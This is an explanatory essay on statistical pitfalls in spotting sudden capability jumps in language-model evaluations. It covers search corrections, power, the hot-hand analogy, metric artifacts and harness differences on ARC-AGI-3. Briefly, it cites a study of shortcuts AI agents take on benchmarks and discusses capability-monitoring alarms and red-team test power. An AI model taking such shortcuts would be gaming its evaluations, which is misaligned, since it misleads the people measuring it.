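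This version of CUSUM is also more likely to place a change point near the ends of the curve, where one of the two averages rests on few checkpoints. With 30 checkpoints, the difference between the averages is twice as noisy for a split after the second checkpoint as for one in the middle. Many of the reported change points fall at step 350, near the start, or at step 28,000 or later in a run of 30,800. Some of the early ones may reflect real learning, but the paper reports no simulated null to separate these from chance. A second method put the average change point for late-learned categories around step 7,000, while CUSUM put it at about 20,400. The researchers preferred CUSUM partly because it distinguished the categories more clearly, which lets the results influence the choice of method.

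*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three straight segments to each curve and takes the first boundary as the point where induction heads, model components that help continue repeated patterns, emerge. This method is a sensible way to date a transition that other evidence has established, but it would also assign a date to a gentle S-shaped rise.

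The evidence for the change point in *The Ignition Index* is weak. The study predicted a sharp rise around step 2,000, when induction heads form, but PELT found one at step 256. The study's control with shuffled labels supports the index as a measure of linguistic structure, but it doesn't show how often PELT would find a change point in an index that merely fluctuates.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* compares the spacing of words in generated text with random spacing. This null can reveal structure in the text, but not whether that structure appeared suddenly. The measures that changed together all came from the same text, so they are not independent confirmations. The agreement across five training runs is better evidence.

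*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) looked for a regular sequence of peaks in the fluctuations of small networks during training. On one dataset, a four-peak pattern fitted well, with an $R^2$ of .86, but the false-positive rate under the null model was 80.2%, so the good fit alone provided almost no evidence that the pattern was real. On another dataset, the false-positive rate was 4.9%.

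*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score and searches for a date when progress sped up. On simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure raised false alarms 38% of the time on average (range 14% to 54%). On real data, it found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in spring 2024, just short of the study's twofold threshold. With so many false alarms, that result is a reason to look further but weak evidence by itself. The threshold could be raised until only 5% of the same simulations produced false alarms.

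### Confirm the jump on other data

A developer who tests the jump on data that played no part in the search does not need to reconstruct the search. The developer can leave out the two checkpoints that formed the largest step and compare the average score of the five checkpoints before them with the average of the five after, allowing for the smooth trend. In the worked example, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.95 points. If noise carries over between checkpoints, a wider gap is safer because the luck that produced the jump may also affect nearby scores.

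New items also help, but only with the part of the exaggeration that comes from the choice of items. A developer without new items can get the same protection by randomly splitting the existing ones before searching, then looking for jumps in one half and measuring their size in the other.

Even an impressive result may fail this step. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) searched for early signs of sudden learning in small networks. One signal seemed to give 34,200 training steps of warning, but in a preplanned confirmation test it raised false alarms on new runs in which the ability never appeared.

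### Testing during training

A developer monitoring a model tests each new checkpoint as it arrives. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test, even though each test looks like a single comparison. If the developer knows the number of checkpoints in advance, they can divide the 5% equally among them.

For a run with no fixed end, the developer can spend the 5% in ever smaller amounts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a schedule that allows the $n$th check an error rate of

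$$\alpha_n = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

These rates add up to $\alpha$ however long the monitoring continues. With $\alpha=.05$, the rate is .03 at the first check and only .00003 at the thirtieth. In the worked example, a step at the thirtieth check would have to exceed about 8.5 points, compared with 6.2 under equal division. This schedule is a poor choice if the developer expects the jump late in training.

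Adding items to a test until the result is significant causes a similar problem. A developer who compares two equally good checkpoints after every 100 items, up to 1,000, has about a 19% chance of seeing a p-value below .05 at some point. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values are invalid when the data determine when to stop. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value with a stated probability, so the developer can stop at any time. After 1,000 items, the simple version in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a 95% interval of about ±9.5 points for a score, compared with ±3 for an ordinary interval.

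An e-process also permits constant checking. It works like a gambler's money in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the gambler starts with \$1 and, for each item whose result changed between two checkpoints, bets 40% of his money that it went from wrong to right. Each win multiplies his money by 1.4, and each loss multiplies it by 0.6. If wins and losses are equally likely, his expected profit is zero, and his chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore reject the null at the 5% level as soon as the gambler's money reaches \$20. *CELEUS* (2026) applies this rule to language-model evaluation.

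In the earlier example with 50 newly right items and 20 newly wrong ones, he finishes with about \$740. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that dividing 1 by the most money he has ever held gives a p-value that stays valid at every look. Here it is at most .0014, compared with .0004 for the test that allows only one look. The developer has to choose the betting rule before seeing each result, and a badly chosen rule can miss a real gain. The guarantee also fails if one small change in the weights changes the results on many items together, because the early results then help predict the later ones.

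The most direct way to check a monitoring rule is to run it on models that can't develop the ability. Howe trained small language models to continue repeated sequences and used a change inside the models that came before this skill as an alarm for it. He also trained models that could not learn the skill, for example because their data contained no repetition, and the alarm did not go off in ten of those runs. He then designed a language in which the earlier change was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where the skill was blocked.

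An alarm that also required the first signs of the skill itself did not go off in either set of ten runs. This is encouraging, but zero false alarms in 20 runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

### Searches that nobody counts

Developers usually examine more curves than the one they report. Twenty tests, three scoring methods and four prompts produce 240 curves with 6,960 steps in total. If all the steps were independent, the largest chance rise in the worked example would be about 8 points. The real figure is lower because the curves overlap, but correcting only for the 29 steps in one curve would still be far too weak.

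The developer also chooses the plot's range and spacing, and a curve that starts in a dip or skips checkpoints can show a steeper climb. Each choice may seem reasonable, and the developer may make it without trying to exaggerate. If the options are recorded, each run of the simulation can try all of them and keep the most striking result, as the developer did.

Selective publication extends the search across research groups. Suppose 100 groups each apply a valid 5% test to one flat curve, and only those that find a significant jump publish. Readers would see about five papers, all reporting jumps that aren't real, even though each p-value was calculated correctly.

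Reporting the unsuccessful searches makes the successful ones easier to judge. Jaffe and Sherburn published both the measure that showed a significant break and the one that didn't. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues reported no significant difference in the comparison they had designed their study around. A developer can do the same by listing every test, metric and prompt tried and showing all the curves over the same range of training. Without such a record, readers can't calculate the right correction and need new data to judge whether the jump is real.

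## Work out how small a jump the data could reveal

Stricter thresholds prevent false alarms, but they also make real jumps easier to miss. A developer who finds no significant jump therefore needs to work out how large a jump the data could have revealed. If the test would usually miss a jump of plausible size, a result of no significant jump is almost no evidence against one.

Gilovich and his colleagues overlooked this in their 1985 hot-hand study. They treated the lack of a significant difference as evidence that there was no hot hand, but their experiment was too small to reveal a realistic one. Ritzwoller and Romano note that several researchers, including Wardrop in 1999, pointed out this lack of power. In 2015, Gilovich still defended the conclusion by saying the samples were "fairly large". *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* replied that they were too small and gave a quick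 calculation. Suppose a player makes 50% of shots after a miss and 55% after a hit. Even with 1,000 shots, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a test would detect the 5-point gap less than half the time.

### The number of shots a test needs

Ritzwoller and Romano give a formula for planning such experiments. It applies to the permutation test that compares shots after a hit with shots after a miss, for players who make half of their shots. If $s$ players take $n$ shots each, the total number of shots needed is about

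$$ns = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}-z_{1-\beta}}{2\zeta\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $\beta$ is the desired power (many textbooks use $\beta$ for the chance of missing the effect). A standard normal variable falls below $z_q$ with probability $q$. $\zeta$ is the share of streaky players, and $\epsilon$ is the amount by which a streaky player's chance of scoring rises after a hit and falls after a miss.

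Suppose every player is streaky and $\epsilon$ is .05, so a hit follows a hit 55% of the time and a miss follows a miss 55% of the time. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the formula gives

$$\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{2\times 1\times 0.05}\right)^2 \approx 620 \text{ shots}.$$

With 100 shots, the power is about 26%. Roughly 50 of the shots follow a hit and 50 follow a miss, so the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of 10 points. The real gap is also 10 points, or one standard error, but the observed gap must be at least 1.645 standard errors to be significant.

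Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the required number of shots, to about 2,500. The number also quadruples if the hot hand keeps its original size but only half of the players have it.

Tests based on longer streaks use fewer shots. For streaks of three, the standard error doubles and the 2 in the formula's denominator disappears. Ritzwoller and Romano's generous upper limit for a realistic hot hand was a group in which half the players are streaky, with $\epsilon$ at 3.8 points. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 17,000 shots. The Cornell players took about 2,500, giving about 25% power. The 1985 test had even less power because streak selection bias lowered the expected difference by 8 points, more than this hot hand would have raised it.

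The same data could still rule out much larger effects. The fans in the 1985 survey expected a 19-point gap between shots after a single hit and shots after a single miss. The average gap across all the Cornell players has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 19-point gap would have been hard to miss. The experiment could therefore test what fans believed, even though it was too small to show that there was no hot hand.

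### A hit is a weak sign of a hot hand

Even a large hot hand can produce only a small gap between shots after hits and shots after misses. Suppose a player spends half the time in a hot state, making 60% of shots, and half in a cold state, making 40%. Each state lasts so long that it almost never changes between one shot and the next. After a hit, the chance that the player is hot is only 60%, so the expected success rate on the next shot is

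$$0.6\times 0.6 + 0.4\times 0.4 = 52\%.$$

The chance of a hit is 52% after a hit and 48% after a miss. The gap is only 4 points, even though the hot and cold states differ by 20, because many hits come from the cold state and many misses from the hot one. Statisticians call this attenuation. Detecting a 20-point gap with 80% power would take about 150 shots, but detecting a 4-point gap takes about 3,900.

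Streaks of three are a better sign of the player's state. After three hits the player is hot 77% of the time, and the gap in hit rate between shots after three hits and shots after three misses grows to about 11 points. The standard error is also larger, which cancels much of that benefit, but the test still needs only about 2,100 shots instead of 3,900.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2014), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, simulated players who switch between a normal state and a less common hot one. They compared the success rate after three or more hits with the rate on all other shots:

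| True gain in the hot state (points) | Average measured gain (points) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 9 |
| 40 | 17 |

Across all the versions of this model they tried, every test they examined had an average power below 50%, even with 900 shots. How far the measured gain falls below the true gain depends on what causes the hot hand. When they simulated players for whom the three hits themselves raised the success rate, the measured gain was not too small, because the streak identified the hot state exactly.

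A single pass on a test item is a similarly weak sign that a model has learned a skill. Averaging over many items or attempts helps, but the choice of items can still dilute a jump. If only 100 of a test's 1,000 items require the new skill, a 30-point rise in the model's success rate on those items raises the overall score by only 3 points. The full test has about 3.2 times less item noise than the 100 items alone, but the jump is ten times smaller. A developer who can identify the relevant items in advance should test them separately.

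Misplacing the jump in time also shrinks its measured size. If a developer compares five checkpoints with the next five but puts the boundary one checkpoint too early or too late, the difference captures only 80% of the jump. If the boundary is off by two, it captures 60%.

### The smallest step a curve can reveal

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the minimum detectable effect as the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably distinguish from noise. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, it is 2.49 standard errors in a test for a rise only, and 2.8 in a test for a change in either direction.

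Suppose again that checkpoint noise is independent and has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Comparing the average of $m$ checkpoints before a possible step with the average of $m$ after it gives a minimum detectable step of

$$2.49 \times 1.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}.$$

If the developer searches 29 possible locations, the stricter threshold raises the multiplier from 2.49 to about 3.77:

| Checkpoints on each side | Location chosen in advance (points) | Any of 29 locations (points) |
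|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Averaging five checkpoints lowers the smallest detectable jump by more than searching raises it. But if the noise in neighbouring checkpoints has a correlation of 0.5, and that correlation halves with each further checkpoint between them, the two figures for five checkpoints rise to 3.2 and 4.9 points.

The table's figures also apply only if the score would otherwise be flat or the developer already knows its slope. If the developer has to estimate the slope from the same ten checkpoints, a steady rise is hard to distinguish from a step, and the minimum detectable step doubles from 2.4 to 4.8 points. With 15 checkpoints on each side of the step and a straight trend, the minimum is about 2.7 points.

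The best way to detect smaller jumps depends on the main source of noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example from Miller's work on error bars where sampling more answers per question reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. When checkpoint noise is the main source, averaging over more checkpoints helps more.

Developers can also average the weights of several checkpoints and test the merged model. *MaP* (2025) shows that merging $N$ checkpoints divides the variance of the noise in the weights by $N$ if that noise is independent. The score's variance need not fall by the same factor, and the merged model may outperform all of the original checkpoints. To look for a step, a developer should merge the same number of checkpoints on each side of its suspected location and never merge checkpoints from opposite sides.

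The same checkpoints can reveal a small difference on one test but only a large one on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compares two 3-billion-parameter models trained on educational web text, one of which first trained on artificial data. That model's average score on reading, science and similar tests was 1.0 point higher, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across checkpoints. On the grammar test BLiMP, it scored 1.5 points lower, with a standard deviation of 3.9. If the six checkpoints were independent, the smallest difference they could reliably reveal would be about 0.5 points on the average and about 4.5 points on BLiMP. This comparison therefore can't rule out an effect of 2 or 3 points on grammar. The paper's broader conclusion about grammar has more support because it also rests on other models and data mixtures.

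### Why five model sizes are not enough

With one run at each of a few model sizes, a permutation test may be unable to detect any jump. Suppose a developer trains models of five sizes and predicts that the two largest will score higher than the other three. If size made no difference, every pair of models would be equally likely to get the top two scores. There are ten pairs, so even if the two largest models do score highest, the p-value is .1.

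| Models | Predicted to score highest | Possible groups | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sizes, one run each | 2 | 10 | .100 |
| 6 sizes, one run each | 3 | 20 | .050 |
| 8 sizes, one run each | 3 | 56 | .018 |
| 5 sizes, two runs each | 4 | 210 | .005 |

*Locally Differentially Private Two-Sample Testing* (2025) notes that a permutation test is conservative when its significance level falls between the p-values it can produce. In the first row, every possible p-value is above 5%, so the test never rejects the null hypothesis and its power is zero. A randomised rule could restore the 5% false-alarm rate by rejecting on a coin flip whenever the two largest models came out on top, but its power could not exceed 50%, even for an enormous jump.

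Adding test items doesn't lower the limit. Even if a million items measured each of the five scores almost perfectly, there would still be only ten ways to choose two models. The developer could get a tiny p-value by shuffling results between items instead, but that would only show that these particular models differ, which could still be due to one lucky training run. Only more models, either at new sizes or from repeated runs, can lower the limit.

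Software can hide the limit by taking a random sample of shuffles and reporting the share that match the real result as the p-value. With five sizes and 20 random shuffles, there is a 12% chance that none match, in which case the program reports a p-value of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) argues that this is unjustified because a valid p-value takes no extra computation. With ten possible groups, the developer can list them all instead of sampling.

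A large jump can be well supported even when the permutation test gives a p-value of .1. The test uses only the order of the models' scores, so a rise of 58 points gives the same p-value as a rise of half a point. If repeated runs at one size vary by about a point, a 58-point rise is far too large to be ordinary seed variation, provided that runs at the larger size vary by a similar amount. Even a very small p-value from this test would show only that larger models do better, which is also true when scores rise steadily.

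### How to report that no jump was found

"No significant jump" can describe very different results. Suppose two developers each compare five checkpoints with the next five, with a standard error of 0.95 points. One measures a rise of 0.5 points and the other 1.5. Neither rise is significant, but adding 1.645 standard errors to each gives upper limits of 2.1 and 3.1 points. The first developer should report that the data are compatible with a jump of up to about 2.1 points.

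If the developer searched many locations, the upper limit should cover all of them. Suppose the largest of 29 such differences is 1.8 points, which is not significant after correction. The largest jump still compatible with the data is then about 3.4 points. This limit needs no correction for the search if the curve has at most one jump, because only the comparison at the jump's true location could wrongly rule out that jump.

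*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which studies how the stored memories of language models drift between models, reports a minimum detectable effect alongside a null result. In a pilot with 172 cases, a step meant to remove ambiguity changed the drift score by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.033. The minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, and detecting a change of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many cases. The paper concludes that the pilot can't distinguish a small effect from no effect.

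Developers should calculate the minimum detectable effect before running a test, while they can still change the test's size. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends this for comparisons between full-precision language models and versions that store their weights less precisely to save memory. It argues that such comparisons routinely have too little statistical power.

To claim that no important jump occurred, the developer also has to say what size would be important. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. He calculates the number of items needed to show that a difference is smaller than a margin $m$ as

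$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $p_d$ is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In his data, compressed models and their originals typically disagreed on 14% of MMLU items, so a margin of 2 points requires about 2,160 items.

The formula is right for ruling out a rise larger than $m$. It gives 80% power if there is no real change and item noise is the only noise. Singh uses it to rule out both a rise and a fall. Its power is then only about 60%, because both limits have to fall within the margin. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores 80% power and raises the number of items needed to about 3,000.

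In safety testing, a set of prompts can be too small to compare two models but large enough to put a useful upper limit on one model's rate of unsafe answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts and another that does so half as often. A test with AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect the difference only 22.6% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. But if a model gave no unsafe answers to 520 prompts drawn at random from a larger set, its true rate on that larger set would probably be below about 0.6%. A developer could report that limit even though the test can't show whether the rate has doubled since the last checkpoint.

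### Why weak tests exaggerate what they find

Low power also makes significant results misleading, even without a search. If the true effect is smaller than the significance threshold, only a measurement that luck has inflated can pass. Suppose a curve has a real 2-point step at a location chosen in advance, with the same 1.5 points of independent noise:

| Checkpoints on each side | Power | Average measured step when significant (points) |
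|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 68% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 99% | 2.0 |

With one checkpoint on each side of the step, the test misses the step about three quarters of the time. When the test does detect it, the estimated size is more than twice the true size.

This may explain part of the 13-point hot hand in the Cornell data. With a standard error of 4.7 points, the average difference had to exceed about 7.7 points to be significant. If the true average were 3.8 points, as in Ritzwoller and Romano's imagined group, significant results would average about 10 points. The 13-point estimate is therefore more consistent with a modest hot hand than it first appears, although it doesn't rule out a large one.

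The problem is worse for individual players. With 100 shots per player and a correction for testing 26 players, a player's hit rate had to be about 29 percentage points higher after a hit than after a miss to stand out. Shooter 109's corrected gap was 38 points. Ritzwoller and Romano point out that, taken literally, this means he shot like one of the best players in the NBA after a hit and like one of the worst after a miss. His results are strong evidence that his shooting was streaky, but a poor guide to how streaky he or other players usually are.

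A developer who finds a jump with a weak test should therefore estimate its size from new data and report that estimate whether or not it is significant. Reporting it only if it is significant would exaggerate the jump's size again.

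## Check whether the scoring or the setup made the jump

A jump that is still significant after the correction for searching and reappears on new items is very probably a real rise in the score. But a score can jump without any sudden change in the model. All-or-nothing scoring can turn steady progress into a steep climb, and a new prompt or tool can raise the score of a model whose weights have not changed. A larger test doesn't rule out either cause, because both would still produce the jump.

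### How all-or-nothing scoring bends a curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent came from the researchers' choice of metric. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and an answer earns credit only if all $L$ of its tokens are right. The score is then $p^L$. For ten-token answers:

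| Tokens right | Whole answers right | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 35% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

Raising the share of correct tokens from 70% to 80% adds 8 points to the score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 25. The last column doesn't curve this way. It is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

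To bring in model size, they assumed that the average error per token falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters $N$, as scaling laws suggest. The score is then

$$\text{score} \approx e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ a negative one. A longer answer moves the climb to larger models but makes it no steeper on the usual logarithmic axis. The steepness depends on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is −0.5, going from 5% to 50% takes a model about 19 times larger. If it is −0.1, it takes one about two million times larger. All-or-nothing scoring therefore produces a sharp jump only on tasks where the error per token is already falling fast.

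The assumption that tokens are independent is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's errors cluster so strongly that the tokens in each answer are either all right or all wrong, the score equals the token accuracy, and the scoring doesn't change the shape of the curve. A developer can check this by plotting $p^L$ next to the real score, where $p$ is the measured token accuracy and $L$ is the answer length in tokens. If the real score jumps much more sharply than $p^L$, the metric doesn't fully explain the jump.

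### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their argument on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Scores on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size when only fully correct answers earned credit, but improved gradually when the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance. The all-or-nothing score also fell with answer length, roughly as $p^L$ implies.

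Because the outputs stayed the same, only the scoring can explain the difference between the two curves. But four models are too few to show that progress was smooth. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and an abrupt change could easily occur between those two sizes.

The researchers could not query the other models with claimed emergent abilities, so they used published BIG-bench results. In Wei's hand-labelled list, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics: exact string match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit if the right option gets the highest probability. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those metrics. If most results use them, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the metric made no difference.

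A second check avoids that problem. The researchers rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes experiments that produced jumps on purpose. In one, small networks learned to compress and rebuild images, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Counting an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff made the ability seem to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

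Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that searching many combinations of task, metric and model family could turn up some that look emergent by chance. They count at least 220 tasks in BIG-bench, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million).

The paper says that language models may still have real emergent abilities. Schaeffer sounded more certain when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports the paper's narrower claim.

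### When a score of zero hides some ability

Schaeffer and colleagues' other explanation is a sampling artifact, in which a test is too small to reliably detect a low success rate. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance ($.995^{100}$) of getting nothing right on a 100-item test. On the plot, it then seems to lack the ability completely. When the researchers generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

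This floor effect can make steady growth look like a jump. Suppose five models have true success rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5%, each five times the last. On 100 items, the two weakest models will both score zero about 55% of the time. On 10,000 items, they would get about 10 and 50 right, and the steady growth would be visible on a logarithmic axis.

After zero successes in $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. The limit is the rate $r$ at which a run of $n$ failures would happen only 5% of the time:

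$$(1-r)^n = .05, \qquad r \approx \frac{-\ln .05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero out of 100 is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and zero out of 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. Developers should plot that upper limit along with the zero. By the same rule, they need about 600 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time.

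The problem is worse on multiple-choice tests, because guessing makes the first signs of knowledge hard to detect. A model that knows 1% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest has an expected score of 25.75%, compared with 25% for a model that only guesses. Telling the two apart with 80% power takes about 21,000 items, more than MMLU contains.

### Replies to the mirage argument

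*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts that many jumps disappear under a different metric but denies that all emergence is a mirage. Reasoning requires a chain of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin everything after it. For such tasks, users may need the whole answer to be correct. For example, a program with 95% of its tokens right will usually not run. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this argument when they say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

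The post's other objection is that researchers who find a smooth metric only after seeing the large model's results have explained the jump but not predicted it. Researchers often don't know how to divide a complex task into parts that improve smoothly, especially before any model has solved it. A fair test would fit the curve to the small models alone and record a forecast for the next size.

Even a good forecast of token accuracy may not predict the score well. If all 100 tokens in an answer must be correct, a token accuracy of 98% gives a score of 13%, and 99% gives 37%. A one-point error in the token accuracy forecast therefore becomes an error of more than 20 points in the score forecast.

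Some jumps also appear under a continuous metric. The post describes networks learning parity, the task of determining whether a particular set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Their loss, a continuous measure of error, fell abruptly when their error rate did. Only the weights on the relevant bits changed more gradually, and nobody could have tracked those without knowing which bits mattered. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated training runs can split into failures and successes even under continuous metrics.

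The Pythia counting curve is less clear, because a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 is almost invisible on a linear axis. A developer should also plot the logarithm of the probability before concluding that nothing changed until the jump.

### What rescoring can show

Rescoring saved outputs can show that a model was improving before its score moved, but the rise in fully correct answers is still real. If token accuracy goes from 80% to 90% on a test of 1,000 ten-token answers, the model gets about 240 more answers fully correct. That matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, including a safety team concerned about a dangerous task with ten steps.

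The smoother metric may also measure a different skill. For example, the sum of 1,234 and 5,678 is 6,912, but a model that adds each column without carrying would write 6,802, which has two of the four digits right. Edit distance could improve steadily as larger models learned to add columns, even if the ability to carry still appeared suddenly.

Since one metric can often smooth a curve that another sharpens, the developer should name the second metric before rescoring and publish both curves.

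### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Changes to the test setup can move scores even when the metric stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with a human baseline. The harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game, controls what the model can remember between moves.

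ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes its two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

ARC Prize's list of results from November 2026 gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 100%. That was with the adapter. On the Standard harness the model scored 70.3%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Both scores come from the same model, so the 30-point gap cannot be a gain in ability between two versions. With the scores of its predecessor from September, there are four results to compare:

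| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the Standard harness, the newer model gained 7.6 points. With the adapter it gained 0.1, because there was almost no room left to improve. A developer who took one score from each column could report a rise of 37 points or a fall of 30.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix by accident. ARC Prize's list gives one score per model, with GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. According to The Decoder, the July score came from the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The September score matches the adapter result. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, so the like-for-like rise was probably about 55 points, still a huge gain in two months but well short of the 92-point difference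 between the listed scores.

The harness can change which model ranks first. Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead on the Standard harness, at 81.2%, but ARC Prize lists it at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI drew attention to the problem in July 2026 with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. One setting kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between steps, and the other summarised old context instead of cutting it off. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests them against what happens in the game. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.33% on the official harness. Some of the rise may be a search effect, because the researchers took games that scored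 below 80, reran them at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the adapter to see what a model can do with its provider's own features. An evaluation curve needs the same harness at every point. The larger danger in a safety test is a weak harness, since anyone who took 13% as the limit of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability would have badly underestimated it.

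### Answer formats, graders and prompts

A less visible change, such as in how the model formats its answers, can have the same effect. Suppose a model solves 60% of 1,000 problems at each of two checkpoints, but at the first it writes half of its correct answers in a form that the marking program can't read. The score rises from 30% to 60%, a gain of about 14 standard errors, only because the model has learned to follow the answer format. That skill is useful, but the test isn't meant to measure it.

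Changing the grader can also change the score, especially when the grader is another language model. If a grader wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers and its replacement rejects 5%, the score of a model that is right half the time rises from 40% to 47.5%. Developers can check for both problems by saving every output, regrading them all with one grader and counting the answers it could not read.

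Testing the effect of a new prompt or tool requires new outputs. If the later checkpoint had a calculator or worked examples in its prompt, the developer should test both checkpoints with and without that help, which gives four scores like those in the ARC-AGI-3 table. The developer should then measure the gain between checkpoints within each setup. If the two gains differ a lot, the later checkpoint may have become better at using the tool, and the developer should say so instead of averaging the gains.

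### Test items in the training data

A model that saw the test items during training may recall the answers instead of working them out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items enter the training data between two checkpoints, and the model's accuracy on those items rises from 50% to 100%. If nothing else changes, the overall score rises by 5 percentage points, or about 7 paired standard errors.

Searching the training data for copies of the test items catches some leaks but not all. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts that AI agents take, reviews earlier findings that a search for matching text can miss paraphrased items and that items can enter the training data through datasets built from the benchmark. Developers can also leak information without copying any items, by checking the same test repeatedly and keeping whatever raises the score.

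*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader search, in which developers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Test organisers can also limit access to test items. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports the best scores only on its private and semi-private sets.

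The most direct check for a leak is to write new items of the same kind and test both checkpoints on them. Testing only the later checkpoint is not enough, because it may score lower on the new items just because they are harder. If the earlier checkpoint scores 50% on both sets and the later one scores 55% on the old items but still 50% on the new, a leak is the most likely explanation, provided the new set is large enough to detect a 5-point gain.

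### Scheduled changes in training

Sometimes a jump is real, but the developer caused it by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Many training recipes do this towards the end of the run. Large updates keep pushing the weights back and forth around a good solution, while smaller ones let them settle, so scores can rise quickly when the rate falls. It is therefore misleading to compare a finished small model with an unfinished large one whose learning rate is still high.

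A new mix of training data can also produce a jump. If the developer adds a lot of maths data at training step 100,000 and the maths score climbs soon afterwards, the model has probably learned some maths. But the climb is poor evidence that further training on the same data would produce another climb, or that the model would have gained the ability without the new data.

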